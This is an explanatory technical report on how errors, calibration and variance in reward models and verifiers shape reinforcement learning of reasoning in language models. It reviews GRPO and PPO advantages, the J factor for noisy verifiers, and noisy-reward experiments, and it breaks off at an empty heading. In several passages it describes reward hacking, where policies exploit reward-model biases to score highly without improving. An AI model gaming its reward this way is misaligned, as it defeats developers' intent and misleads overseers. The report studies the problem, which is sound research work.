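# How the accuracy and calibration of reward models affect whether reinforcement learning brings out reasoning in language models

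## Reward models, calibration and reasoning: the basic ideas

A large language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. One method of further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers have found that this can lead a model to reason, that is, to write out intermediate steps, check them and sometimes start again before it answers. The reward can come from two sources, both of which make mistakes. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the answer with a key. For most other requests no key exists, so the reward comes from a second model that has learned to imitate human judgements.

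It is not obvious how much mistakes in the rewards matter. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a model with 7 billion parameters still learned mathematics well when a large share of its rewards were wrong. They also found that a model with 3 billion parameters failed to develop strong reasoning on open-ended questions when trained with ordinary learned rewards, but succeeded once they corrected the reward scores. Explaining both results requires some technical background.

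### Training on a reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In each round, the policy receives a prompt and generates several responses, with some randomness so that they differ. The scoring system gives each response a reward. The training algorithm computes each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the reward expected for that prompt, and adjusts the policy to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted policy.

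The two common algorithms get their expectation from different places. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) uses the average over a group of responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model of that name, gives the GRPO advantage of response i in a group of n as

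Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where r is the reward and std the standard deviation. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. Four are enough to see the effect of an error. If only the first response is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages come to about +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. Now let the checker wrongly accept the second response as well. The rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. So the mistake encourages a bad response and also takes away over 40% of the encouragement that the good one should have had. And if all four responses get the same reward, nothing stands out from the average and the prompt teaches the policy nothing, which is why the spread of the rewards (the reward variance) matters as well as their correctness.

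Both algorithms then weight the advantage by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one, and clip that ratio so that one batch cannot move the policy too far. They usually also penalise the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek preferred GRPO partly because PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, which takes more memory and compute. Another reason was that this network has to predict the final reward from a half-written response, which is difficult when a model reasons at length because it may later contradict what it has written so far. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO used a common default setting, but came close to it after tuning.

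Nothing in either update refers to whether a response is any good. Only the reward enters.

### Reward models and verifiers

A reward model is trained on human or AI judgements to score responses. It is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores as the reward.

The pairwise kind learns from comparisons. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then fits the scores to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, under which the probability that response y beats response y′ is

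p(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over the collected pairs, where y⁺ is the response that people preferred, which makes their actual choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities because they depend only on differences, so a score of 3.2 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores.

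Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give several reasons for asking people to compare responses instead of scoring them. A ranking of N responses yields N(N−1)/2 pairs to train on, while N scores yield only N examples. People also find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give one an exact score, and they do it more consistently.

A pointwise reward model scores each response by itself and fits the score to a label. Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind on HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset of open-ended questions with two responses each. They labelled the more helpful response 1 and the less helpful one 0, and the model learned to minimise the squared difference between its score and the label. Squared error against a 0-or-1 label pulls the score towards the probability that the label is 1, so each score can be interpreted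 without comparing it to another. A score of 0.8 should mean that about four in five similar responses are labelled 1. Lv and colleagues describe the result as a measure of absolute helpfulness, which slightly overstates it because the labels came from comparisons. A poor response could be labelled 1 and a decent one 0, depending on the response each was paired with.

One system can use both pairwise and pointwise reward models. For the non-reasoning part of its training, DeepSeek used a pairwise model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, and a pointwise model for safety, trained on responses that annotators had labeled safe or unsafe.

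A verifier is any program or model that marks a response right or wrong. An answer checker compares the final answer with a reference, and a set of unit tests runs the policy's code and checks the output. Training on these marks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), treats RLHF and RLVR as the same decision problem in which the reward has different meanings, and that seems right. The distinction is even less clear when the verifier is a language model acting as judge, particularly if it has no reference answer.

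Still, the two sources tend to fail in different ways. An answer checker can reject a correct answer because of its formatting, and incomplete unit tests can pass a broken program. A reward model has no outside reference to check against, so it generalises from the judgements it was trained on, which cover a minute fraction of possible prompts and responses. As Chaudhari and colleagues point out, many different scoring functions fit the same judgements perfectly, and almost all of them give wrong scores elsewhere. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the policy keeps changing and, as Pan and colleagues note, produces text further and further from the reward model's training data.

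### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of held-out judgements that a reward model or verifier gets right. For a pairwise model, this is the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. The responses in these pairs may not come from the policy being trained, so a model can be accurate on a benchmark but much less accurate on the responses it scores during training.

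A single accuracy figure also does not show whether the errors are false positives, where a bad response is rewarded, or false negatives, where a good response is not. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues examine when such errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. The answer depends largely on J, which is one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. J gives the share of the true signal that remains after random errors. Errors can also be systematic. If a reward model overrates confident-sounding prose, for example, the policy can learn to write that way. Such an error is exploitable, meaning that it is a false positive tied to a feature the policy can learn to produce. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy learns to produce the feature and collects high rewards without doing what the developers wanted.

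When scores are graded, researchers have to decide what counts as a mistake. Lv and colleagues treat scores below 0.5 as low. They concede that open-ended tasks have no objective standard for a good response, and they call a response good if rewarding it eventually improves test performance. This definition is reasonable, but it means nobody can count false negatives until training is over.

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities that a reward model's scores imply and how often it is right. If one takes all the pairs on which the scores imply 70% confidence, a calibrated model has ranked about 70% of them correctly. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, computes it by sorting the predictions into M bins by their implied probability:

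ECE ≈ Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |fₖ − pₖ|, summed over the bins k = 1, …, M

Here n is the total number of predictions, nₖ is the number in bin k, fₖ is the fraction of those in bin k that matched the true preference, and pₖ is the average probability the model implied for them. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

Two hypothetical pairwise reward models, A and B, score 100 held-out pairs, 50 hard and 50 easy. B's scores are three times A's, so both models rank every pair identically.

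| Pairs | Ranked correctly by both | Confidence implied by A | Confidence implied by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard | 30 (60%) | 60% | 77% |
| 50 easy | 45 (90%) | 90% | 99.9% |

Both models are 75% accurate. Model A has a calibration error of zero. Model B's error is half of 17 points plus half of 10, or about 13.5 points, and all of it is overconfidence.

Tripling every reward model score makes no difference to the policy under GRPO if that score is the whole reward, because the mean and standard deviation triple too and the advantages stay the same. It might make a difference under PPO because, as *DeepSeek-R1* explains, the penalty for drift is part of the reward there, and tripling the scores makes that penalty weigh less. So a high calibration error does not by itself mean bad training. Uneven miscalibration is more worrying, for instance when a model is overconfident about long responses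 and underconfident about short ones, since no single rescaling removes it. A low calibration error does not guarantee a useful reward model either, since a model that implied 50% for every pair would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell better responses from worse ones.

Developers can correct a uniform error after the reward model is trained. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on real user conversations, does this with Platt scaling. It converts a score difference into a confidence by σ(a · difference + b), with a and b fitted on half of the test data. For model B, a would be one third and the error would disappear. Calibration measured after such a fit is a property of the model and the fit together, and the raw scores used as a reward may be less well calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that accuracy and calibration tend to go together in existing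 reward models, though imperfectly. A bigger gap is that researchers measure the calibration of rewards offline, on fixed benchmarks, if they measure it at all (*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 2026).

Papers use "calibration" in different senses. When Lv and colleagues write that they "calibrate" a reward model, they mean that they add a bonus to low scores if the response's reasoning contains phrases such as "let me check". This doesn't fit the scores to observed frequencies, and it could easily increase the calibration error. A clearer name is score correction, which means changing a reward model's scores to offset suspected errors. Other papers, including *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), use "calibration" for the policy's confidence in its own answers, whether the policy states that confidence in words or researchers infer it from the probabilities the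 policy assigns to its text. That is a separate subject, because a policy can be badly overconfident even under a perfectly calibrated reward model. This report covers how well the reward model's probabilities match observed frequencies, and what happens when someone corrects its scores.

### What counts as reasoning

Researchers who say that training has brought out reasoning usually cite some mix of longer step-by-step text, visible checking and backtracking, and higher accuracy on problems the policy has not trained on. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, showed all three. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait", which hardly occurred early on, surged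 after about step 8,000.

Some of the surge in "wait" may simply reflect the higher limit on response length. DeepSeek doubled that limit at step 8,200, at nearly the same point as the surge, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in both length and accuracy to the change.

These signs of reasoning can also move in opposite directions. Lv and colleagues trained a policy on a reasoning pattern reward, which rewards phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning and never checks the answer. Accuracy first rose a great deal. Later it fell while the responses kept getting longer, because the policy kept revisiting its own steps until it reached the length limit before answering. Judged only by response length and how often the policy reconsidered its steps, its reasoning would have seemed to improve. A policy can also gain accuracy just by learning to put its answer in the box where the checker looks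 for it. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. In the experiments of *Cliff* (2026), a method that uses a teacher model to judge a policy's reasoning, the teacher and the automatic verifier agreed on 85 to 90% of responses, and the disagreements included answers that the verifier accepted and the teacher rejected. Some of those rejections will be the teacher's own errors, since agreement was lower with a weaker teacher.

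Accuracy on held-out problems is the hardest of these signs to fake, and a claim about reasoning is much stronger when the model's text changes along with its accuracy. It also helps to distinguish the ways training can fall short, because "reasoning did not appear" could describe a policy that learns slowly, levels off early, or collapses, meaning that its true performance falls as training goes on.

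Elicitation means getting a model to use abilities it already had after pretraining, as opposed to teaching it new ones. Lv and colleagues think elicitation explains most of their gains, because a reward that doesn't depend on the answer is unlikely to teach mathematics. DeepSeek also credits the pretrained model with much of the potential for reasoning, and notes that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If elicitation explains most of the gains, a crude reward might be good enough for a model that already has strong reasoning abilities, while a small model with weaker abilities might need a better one.

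### DeepSeek-R1 and the choice of reward

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and used simple rewards for reasoning tasks. R1-Zero earned one reward for a correct final answer (or for code that passed its tests) and another, equally weighted, for putting its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for these tasks, either to grade final answers or to grade individual steps. It said such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. It added that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already studied reward hacking in training that combined learned rewards with a reward for success.

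DeepSeek still needed learned rewards to train R1 on writing, chat and general questions, and for these it used the helpfulness and safety models. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. A graph in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the helpfulness reward rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, falls. The graph is good evidence that a policy can exploit a general preference model at the expense of its reasoning. It is weaker evidence about reward models built to grade reasoning, because the helpfulness model was trained only on non-reasoning questions and scored only the final summary of each response.

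DeepSeek says that scaling up reinforcement learning is an open challenge for tasks that lack a reliable reward, such as writing. These tasks have no answer key, so the reward has to come from a learned model, which will make some errors. Developers need to find out how much error, and what kind, the training can tolerate.

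## What theory predicts about a faulty reward

Theory is fairly complete for the simplest kind of error, where a verifier marks responses right or wrong and makes mistakes at random. "At random" means the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the response is correct, not on its length, style or wording. Learned reward models need further analysis because they give graded scores, and the distance between two scores can matter as much as their order.

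### How random errors weaken the signal

Let r be the reward that a perfect verifier would give, 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. A faulty verifier gives a bad response a reward of 1 with a probability equal to its false-positive rate (FPR). It gives a good response a reward of 1 unless it makes a false negative, so with probability 1 − FNR. One formula covers both cases:

expected reward = FPR + J · r, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

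If a share g of the policy's responses to the prompt are good, the average reward is FPR + J · g. Subtracting this baseline gives the expected advantage of a response:

(FPR + J · r) − (FPR + J · g) = J · (r − g)

The false-positive rate cancels because it adds the same amount to every response's expected reward. This leaves J(r − g), where r − g is the advantage under a perfect verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, points out that the factor J appears in several separate lines of work, including reinforcement learning research from before language models.

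Suppose a verifier flips 40% of its verdicts, so that both error rates are 0.4 and J is 0.2. If 20% of the policy's responses are good, the expected advantage of a good response falls from 0.8 to 0.16, and that of a bad response goes from −0.2 to −0.04. Both keep their signs but shrink to a fifth of their former size. Given one good and one bad response, the verifier gives the good one the higher reward 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), the bad one the higher reward 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and both the same reward otherwise. J is the difference between 36% and 16%. At 50% flips, each response gets the higher reward 25% of the time, J is zero, and the rewards contain no information about quality. Above 50%, bad responses get higher rewards on average.

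GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which random errors change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected advantages of a good and a bad response differ by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the verifier actually gives. In the example with 20% good responses, this gap is 2.5 with a perfect verifier and 0.40 with a verifier that flips 40% of rewards. The gap shrinks to 16% of its original size, slightly below the 20% expected from J alone.

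J is a better guide to training than accuracy. If only 10% of a policy's responses are good, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its J is zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

### When the policy learns, drifts or gets worse

Rad and colleagues, whose work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extended this reasoning from one update to a whole training run. They treat each prompt as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering, which they call reasoning modes, some good and some bad. They then replace the random sample of responses with its average behaviour (a mean-field analysis) and the separate updates with a smooth flow. With one good and one bad mode, the share of good responses changes at the rate

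dg/dt = η · (J/σ) · [g(1 − g)]²

where η is the learning rate. The factor g(1 − g) enters once because an update needs a contrast between good and bad responses. It enters again because a given change in the policy's internal preference moves a probability most when that probability is near 50%.

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, the share of good responses rises towards 100%. If J is zero, the policy drifts without systematic improvement. If J is below zero, the policy gets steadily worse until bad responses take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, errors affect the speed of learning but not the final outcome. As a rule of thumb, they estimate that J = 0.5 doubles the number of steps needed.

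Under this equation, a policy that never produces a good response does not improve, since g = 0 makes the whole expression zero. This fits the idea that training elicits abilities the model already has. The equation also implies that when several modes are good, the one that was most common at the start displaces the others. Even with a perfect verifier, careful reasoning could therefore be displaced by an equally reliable shortcut that the policy already used more often.

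The same amount of noise also does more harm to a weak policy. By the formula, a 40% flip rate slows learning fivefold on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 25-fold on one that it solves 1% of the time. The second figure is too high for real training because the analysis assumes very large groups, in which a rare success gets a huge advantage. In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of at most about 2.6, and the slowdown is about sevenfold. This comes on top of the slower learning that a weak policy shows even without noise.

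Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They used GRPO with groups of eight and no penalty for drift. The training set had 10,239 problems, with unit tests as the verifier, and they flipped the tests' pass/fail results at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model had about 12.8% accuracy on 594 held-out problems.

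| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

In the experiments, learning changes direction where the theory predicts. The claim that noise slows learning without changing the final result remains open, because the noisy runs all finished below the clean one and training stopped before it was clear whether they would catch up. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this.

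Accuracy also collapsed much faster at J = −0.1 than the formula predicts. An update at J = −0.1 should be several times weaker than one at J = 0.3, but accuracy fell by more than 12 points, while the J = 0.3 runs gained about 3 at most. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the policy, as it got worse, wrote longer responses that ran past the length limit. Those responses got a reward of zero even if they were on the way to a correct program, which would have added false negatives and pushed J further down.

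In the two settings with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly errors disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts the opposite, a faster finish when there are no false negatives. The standard deviation of the rewards, σ, explains the result better. When most responses are bad, a verifier with only false negatives gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward counts for more. A verifier with many false positives rewards most responses, so the occasional good one is hard to distinguish from the rest. If every prompt started at 12.8% accuracy, J/σ would be 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. In groups of eight the difference narrows to 0.75 against 0.60, but the value is still higher with false negatives alone.

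These predictions all assume small steps and fresh responses from the current policy. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping has no first-order effect as long as the steps are much smaller than the clipping limits. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) are more cautious, and argue in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that clipping limits what one can infer from rescaling the gradient alone. J can also change during training as the policy's responses change, and the formula then gives only the current direction.

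The most important assumption is that errors are random. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that idealised training never lowers the chance that the verifier accepts a response. It doesn't guarantee the same for the chance that the response is correct, so an exploitable error can raise acceptance while the policy gets no better. Gupta and Joshi found no theory for exploitable errors comparable to the one Rad and colleagues built for random errors.

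### How a penalty for drift changes the end point

Rad and colleagues' main result applies when there is no penalty for drift. The usual penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference copy. The policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty has an exact formula:

optimal probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

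For a prompt with one good and one bad response, training multiplies the odds of the good one by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is its score minus the bad one's.

If β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives the good response 20% of the time, the odds of the good response are 1 to 4. A reward model that scores the good response 0.9 and the bad one 0.1 multiplies these odds by e⁸, or about 2,981, so the optimal policy gives the good response 99.9% of the time. A second reward model that scores them 0.55 and 0.45 ranks them identically and is just as accurate, but it multiplies the odds by only e, or about 2.7, so the optimal policy gives the good response 40% of the time. More training will not raise that share, because it already maximizes the objective.

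The scale of the scores matters here only relative to β. Dividing β by eight would give the cautious reward model the same optimum as the confident one. A developer who tunes β for each reward model will see less difference between them than one who keeps β fixed. But if the scores contain errors, a smaller β also lets the policy shift further toward responses that are scored too highly.

Random verifier errors shrink the average reward gap between good and bad responses, just as underconfident scores do. If the verifier randomly gets 40% of its verdicts wrong, a good response earns 0.6 on average and a bad one 0.4, so the gap is 0.2 instead of 1. In the same example, the share of good responses at the optimum falls from almost 100% to 65%.

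GRPO needs its own calculation because it first divides the scores by their standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) showed that with a perfect verifier and a KL penalty, GRPO settles at a higher success rate than the reference policy. El Mansouri and colleagues extended this to random errors. If J is positive, the policy still ends up better than the reference, but worse than it would without errors. With the same β and 20% start, their formula gives a final success rate of about 94% under 40% flips. This is higher than the 65% reached without the division because dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.5 doubles the difference between the scores, while the penalty stays the same.

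So random errors can affect where training ends up as well as how fast it proceeds. This does not contradict Rad and colleagues, who also find that a KL penalty stops the policy at an intermediate point that depends on J. Gupta and Joshi use this finding to reconcile the two papers. They add that a fixed training budget has a similar effect, since a policy that learns slowly has learned less when the budget runs out.

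### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The examples so far concern the outcome of training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how long training takes to make progress. In their analysis, this depends on reward variance, which for a given prompt equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. The variance is low when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write, whether or not it ranks them correctly.

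Low variance makes the objective flat. The training algorithm looks for changes to the policy that raise the average score. If all the likely responses score about the same, making some more common and others rarer hardly changes the average, and the algorithm has almost no slope to follow. A flat starting point would not matter much if the slope soon became steeper. Razin and colleagues prove that it cannot do so quickly, because the quantities that govern how fast the slope changes are tiny too. They obtain a lower limit on training time:

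time to improve by a given amount ≥ C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is calculated for the initial policy and averaged over the training prompts. The constant C depends on the desired improvement, the KL weight, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters. The limit applies to the true quality of the responses as well as to the scores. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the limit tenfold.

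In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.1024. With scores of 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.0016, which is 64 times smaller, so the lower limit on training time is four times as long. Ignoring the KL penalty, training in this simple case is actually eight times slower, because the slope is proportional to the difference between the scores.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee high reward variance, because a reward model can rank every possible response correctly and still score the likely ones within a millionth of a point of each other. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while training with one that is wrong about almost every pair can be quick. Their inaccurate model gives one very good response a high score and gets the order of all the others wrong.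 With 100 possible responses, it ranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%. Training still works because the policy only has to become likely to produce that one response, and the time this takes is inversely proportional to the response's initial probability.

Nobody would build such a reward model on purpose, and the theorem does not mean that accuracy is harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well for training and others work badly. The theorem also compares only how long the policy takes to first improve. With longer training, an inaccurate reward model is more likely to lead to reward hacking, which is why Razin and colleagues recommend accuracy. The result applies only to training. If a developer leaves the policy unchanged and uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because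 only the ranking of the responses matters.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose algebraic proofs and well-chosen numerical checks are both good answers, but one reward model gives high scores only to the proofs and another only to the checks. A policy that often writes algebra but almost never checks numbers will get varied scores from the first reward model and nearly constant scores from the second. The reverse holds for a policy with the opposite habits. In the proof, both policies start with the same average quality, so starting quality doesn't explain the difference. A reward model with excellent benchmark accuracy could therefore give varied scores to a large model's attempts but nearly constant scores to a small model's.

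These proofs all simplify training by assuming exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The lower limit on time holds for ordinary language models, but the comparisons between reward models assume a policy with a separate parameter for every possible response, so what it learns about one response does not carry over to similar ones. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is some evidence that the simplifications do not produce the result.

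### What GRPO does to the scale of scores

Razin and colleagues doubt that multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix low variance. An algorithm estimates its slope from a limited sample of responses. When the true slope is almost flat, the estimate is mostly noise, and the multiplication enlarges that noise too. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends.

GRPO cancels out such a rescaling anyway. Scores of 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with +1.73 for the good response. The cautious and confident reward models from the KL example would therefore train a policy identically if their scores contained no noise.

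Real reward scores contain noise, and GRPO amplifies it when the scores in a group have no larger differences. Suppose four equally good responses get 0.501, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.500. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. A difference of a thousandth of a point, which may come from a stray comma, then changes the policy almost as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. A 0-or-1 verifier would have given all four responses the same reward, so they would not have changed the policy.

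GRPO's advantages depend on the size of the real score differences relative to the noise. Suppose 20% of responses are good and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If good responses score 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.1, the advantage gap between them is 2.39, close to the noise-free value of 2.5. If the averages are 0.55 and 0.45, the gap is 0.93. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore compensates for much, but not all, of the smaller score difference. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, makes the advantages depend on the scale of the scores again.

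### Why good calibration is not enough

The cautious reward model in the KL example is badly calibrated because it is underconfident. It gives 0.55 to responses that are always good and 0.45 to responses that are always bad. Calibrating a reward model's scores sometimes makes them more useful for training, but it can also force them close together.

If a pointwise reward model has no information about the responses to a prompt except that 20% of them are good, the only calibrated score s for each response is 0.2. Like the pairwise model that implied 50% for every pair, it is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Its reward variance is zero, so it provides no training signal.

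A model that knows a little can spread its scores a little. For any calibrated scorer, the relation is exact:

average score of good responses − average score of bad responses = Var(s) / (g(1 − g))

This follows because calibration makes the covariance between the score and the true 0-or-1 label equal to the variance of the score. This covariance plays the same role that J plays for a verifier. So the variance of a calibrated reward model's scores on a prompt measures how informative they are about which responses are good. Stretching the scores increases their variance without adding information, so variance doesn't measure this when the model is uncalibrated.

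Suppose a calibrated reward model gives 0.3 to half of the responses and 0.1 to the other half, and 30% and 10% of them are indeed good. The variance of the scores is 0.01, and good responses score only 0.0625 higher than bad ones on average. With a KL weight of 0.1, the optimal policy raises its share of good responses from 20% to about 28%. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the model would be very overconfident about the better half, but the optimal share would rise to 30%. That is the most this model allows, because it gives every response in the better half the same score. The miscalibrated scores are slightly better for training here because the larger gap between them outweighs more of the KL penalty. They would be worse than the calibrated scores if the half with fewer good responses got the higher score.

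A reward model can also be calibrated and informative overall but useless for comparing responses to the same prompt. For example, a policy might get 90% of its responses right on easy prompts and 10% on hard ones, while the reward model has learned to recognise only how hard a prompt is. It gives 0.9 to every response to an easy prompt and 0.1 to every response to a hard one. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and with a cut-off at 0.5 they classify 90% of responses correctly. But training compares responses to the same prompt, which all get the same score, so the reward provides no training signal. Anyone who measures accuracy, calibration or variance across a mixed set of prompts could miss this problem.

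Calibration is still useful when a score has to mean the same thing across prompts, or when a developer wants to know how far to trust it. But a policy's learning depends on how well the scores separate its correct responses from its incorrect ones, and calibrated scores can match the overall rate of correct responses without doing this.

### When long reasoning is worth its cost

None of these results is directly about whether a policy starts to reason. A simple example, made up for this report along with its numbers, shows how they could apply to that question.

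A policy can answer a question at once or reason at length first. Long reasoning raises its chance of a correct answer by an amount d, which can be called the success advantage. It also has a fixed cost of 0.02 in reward, from a penalty on length, for instance, or from lost formatting rewards. With a verifier that makes random errors, the false-positive rate cancels as before, and the expected gain from reasoning at length is

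gain = J · d − 0.02

Errors in the reward reduce the benefit of reasoning without changing its drawbacks. Suppose long reasoning raises a large model's success rate by 0.30 but a small model's by only 0.05, because the small model makes more mistakes along the way.

| | Gain at J = 0.7 | Gain at J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Large model (d = 0.30) | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Small model (d = 0.05) | +0.015 | −0.005 |

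Training favours long reasoning in the large model when J is above about 0.07, and in the small model when J is above 0.4. At J = 0.7 it therefore favours long reasoning in both, while at J = 0.3 the small model learns to answer at once. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change these thresholds because it cannot change the sign of a gain.

This result does not contradict Rad and colleagues' prediction that any positive J leads to learning, because their model rewards only correctness. Here, the cost is a second reward that the verifier's errors do not affect.

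Even where reasoning raises the small model's expected reward, the gain may be too small to learn from. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is close to 0.5 when about half the responses earn it. A gain of 0.015 then exceeds the sampling error only after roughly 2,200 responses with reasoning and as many without, compared with about 14 of each for the large model's gain of 0.19. A short training run could end before the small model has learned to favor reasoning.

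The result depends on the small model benefiting much less from long reasoning, which is plausible but needs evidence. It also depends on reasoning having a cost. Without one, even the small model would gain from reasoning at any J above zero, though slowly.

Errors that fall more heavily on long responses could do more damage than random ones. Suppose a direct answer succeeds 30% of the time in both models, the false-positive rate is 0.1 and the false-negative rate is 0.2, which gives J = 0.7 as before. If the false-negative rate then rises to 0.3 for long responses only, perhaps because the reward model's training data contained few of them, the small model's gain drops from +0.015 to −0.02 and it stops reasoning, while the large model's gain drops from +0.19 to +0.13 and it keeps reasoning. Raising the scores of long responses enough to offset the extra rejections would restore the small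 model's incentive to reason. The bonus that Lv and colleagues give to low-scoring responses with reasoning phrases could work this way, if their reward model had this bias.

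## Experiments that inject errors into a correct reward

Researchers can test these predictions by taking a reliable verifier, corrupting a chosen share of its rewards, and training the same model with and without the errors. The experiments mostly confirm that a policy can learn from very noisy rewards as long as the errors are random. When the errors follow a pattern the policy can learn, even a low error rate can ruin training.

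### Flipping the rewards for whole questions

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using an answer checker that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They used PPO with four responses per question and no penalty for drift from the starting model. They then repeated the training with the rewards flipped on a random 10% to 50% of questions. All four responses to a flipped question got the opposite reward, so wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0.

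The policy started at about 5% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. It peaked at 75.85% without flips and at 72.02% with flips on 40% of questions. Flip rates below 40% made little difference to final accuracy or learning speed. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed. Results were similar but much less steady on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On both tests, the policy peaked higher with 20% flips than without flips. The higher peak is probably due to chance, at least on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

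Lv and colleagues suggest that noise did so little harm because responses with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning that is worth rewarding. Their flipping experiment doesn't establish this, because with 40% of rewards flipped, a correct response still receives a higher average reward than a wrong one. The theory therefore predicts learning even if the wrong responses contain nothing of value. Their experiments that reward only reasoning phrases are better evidence for their idea.

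How quickly the policy learned is more surprising than that it learned at all. With 40% of rewards flipped, the expected signal is a fifth of its normal size, yet the policy came within four points of the result with correct rewards in the same 150 steps. This may be because developers usually train with optimisers that rescale each step, so a uniformly weaker signal does not shrink the steps in proportion.

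Qwen-2.5-3B also came close to the accuracy it reached with correct rewards when up to 40% of rewards were flipped, though it learned more slowly than the 7B model. Llama-3.1-8B, although it is larger, did much worse than the Qwen models even with correct rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero at 30% flips. Lv and colleagues limit their claim of robustness to models with strong reasoning abilities. Gupta and Joshi point out that J is still 0.4 at 30% flips, so the noise should only have slowed Llama's learning.

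### Flipping the rewards for single responses

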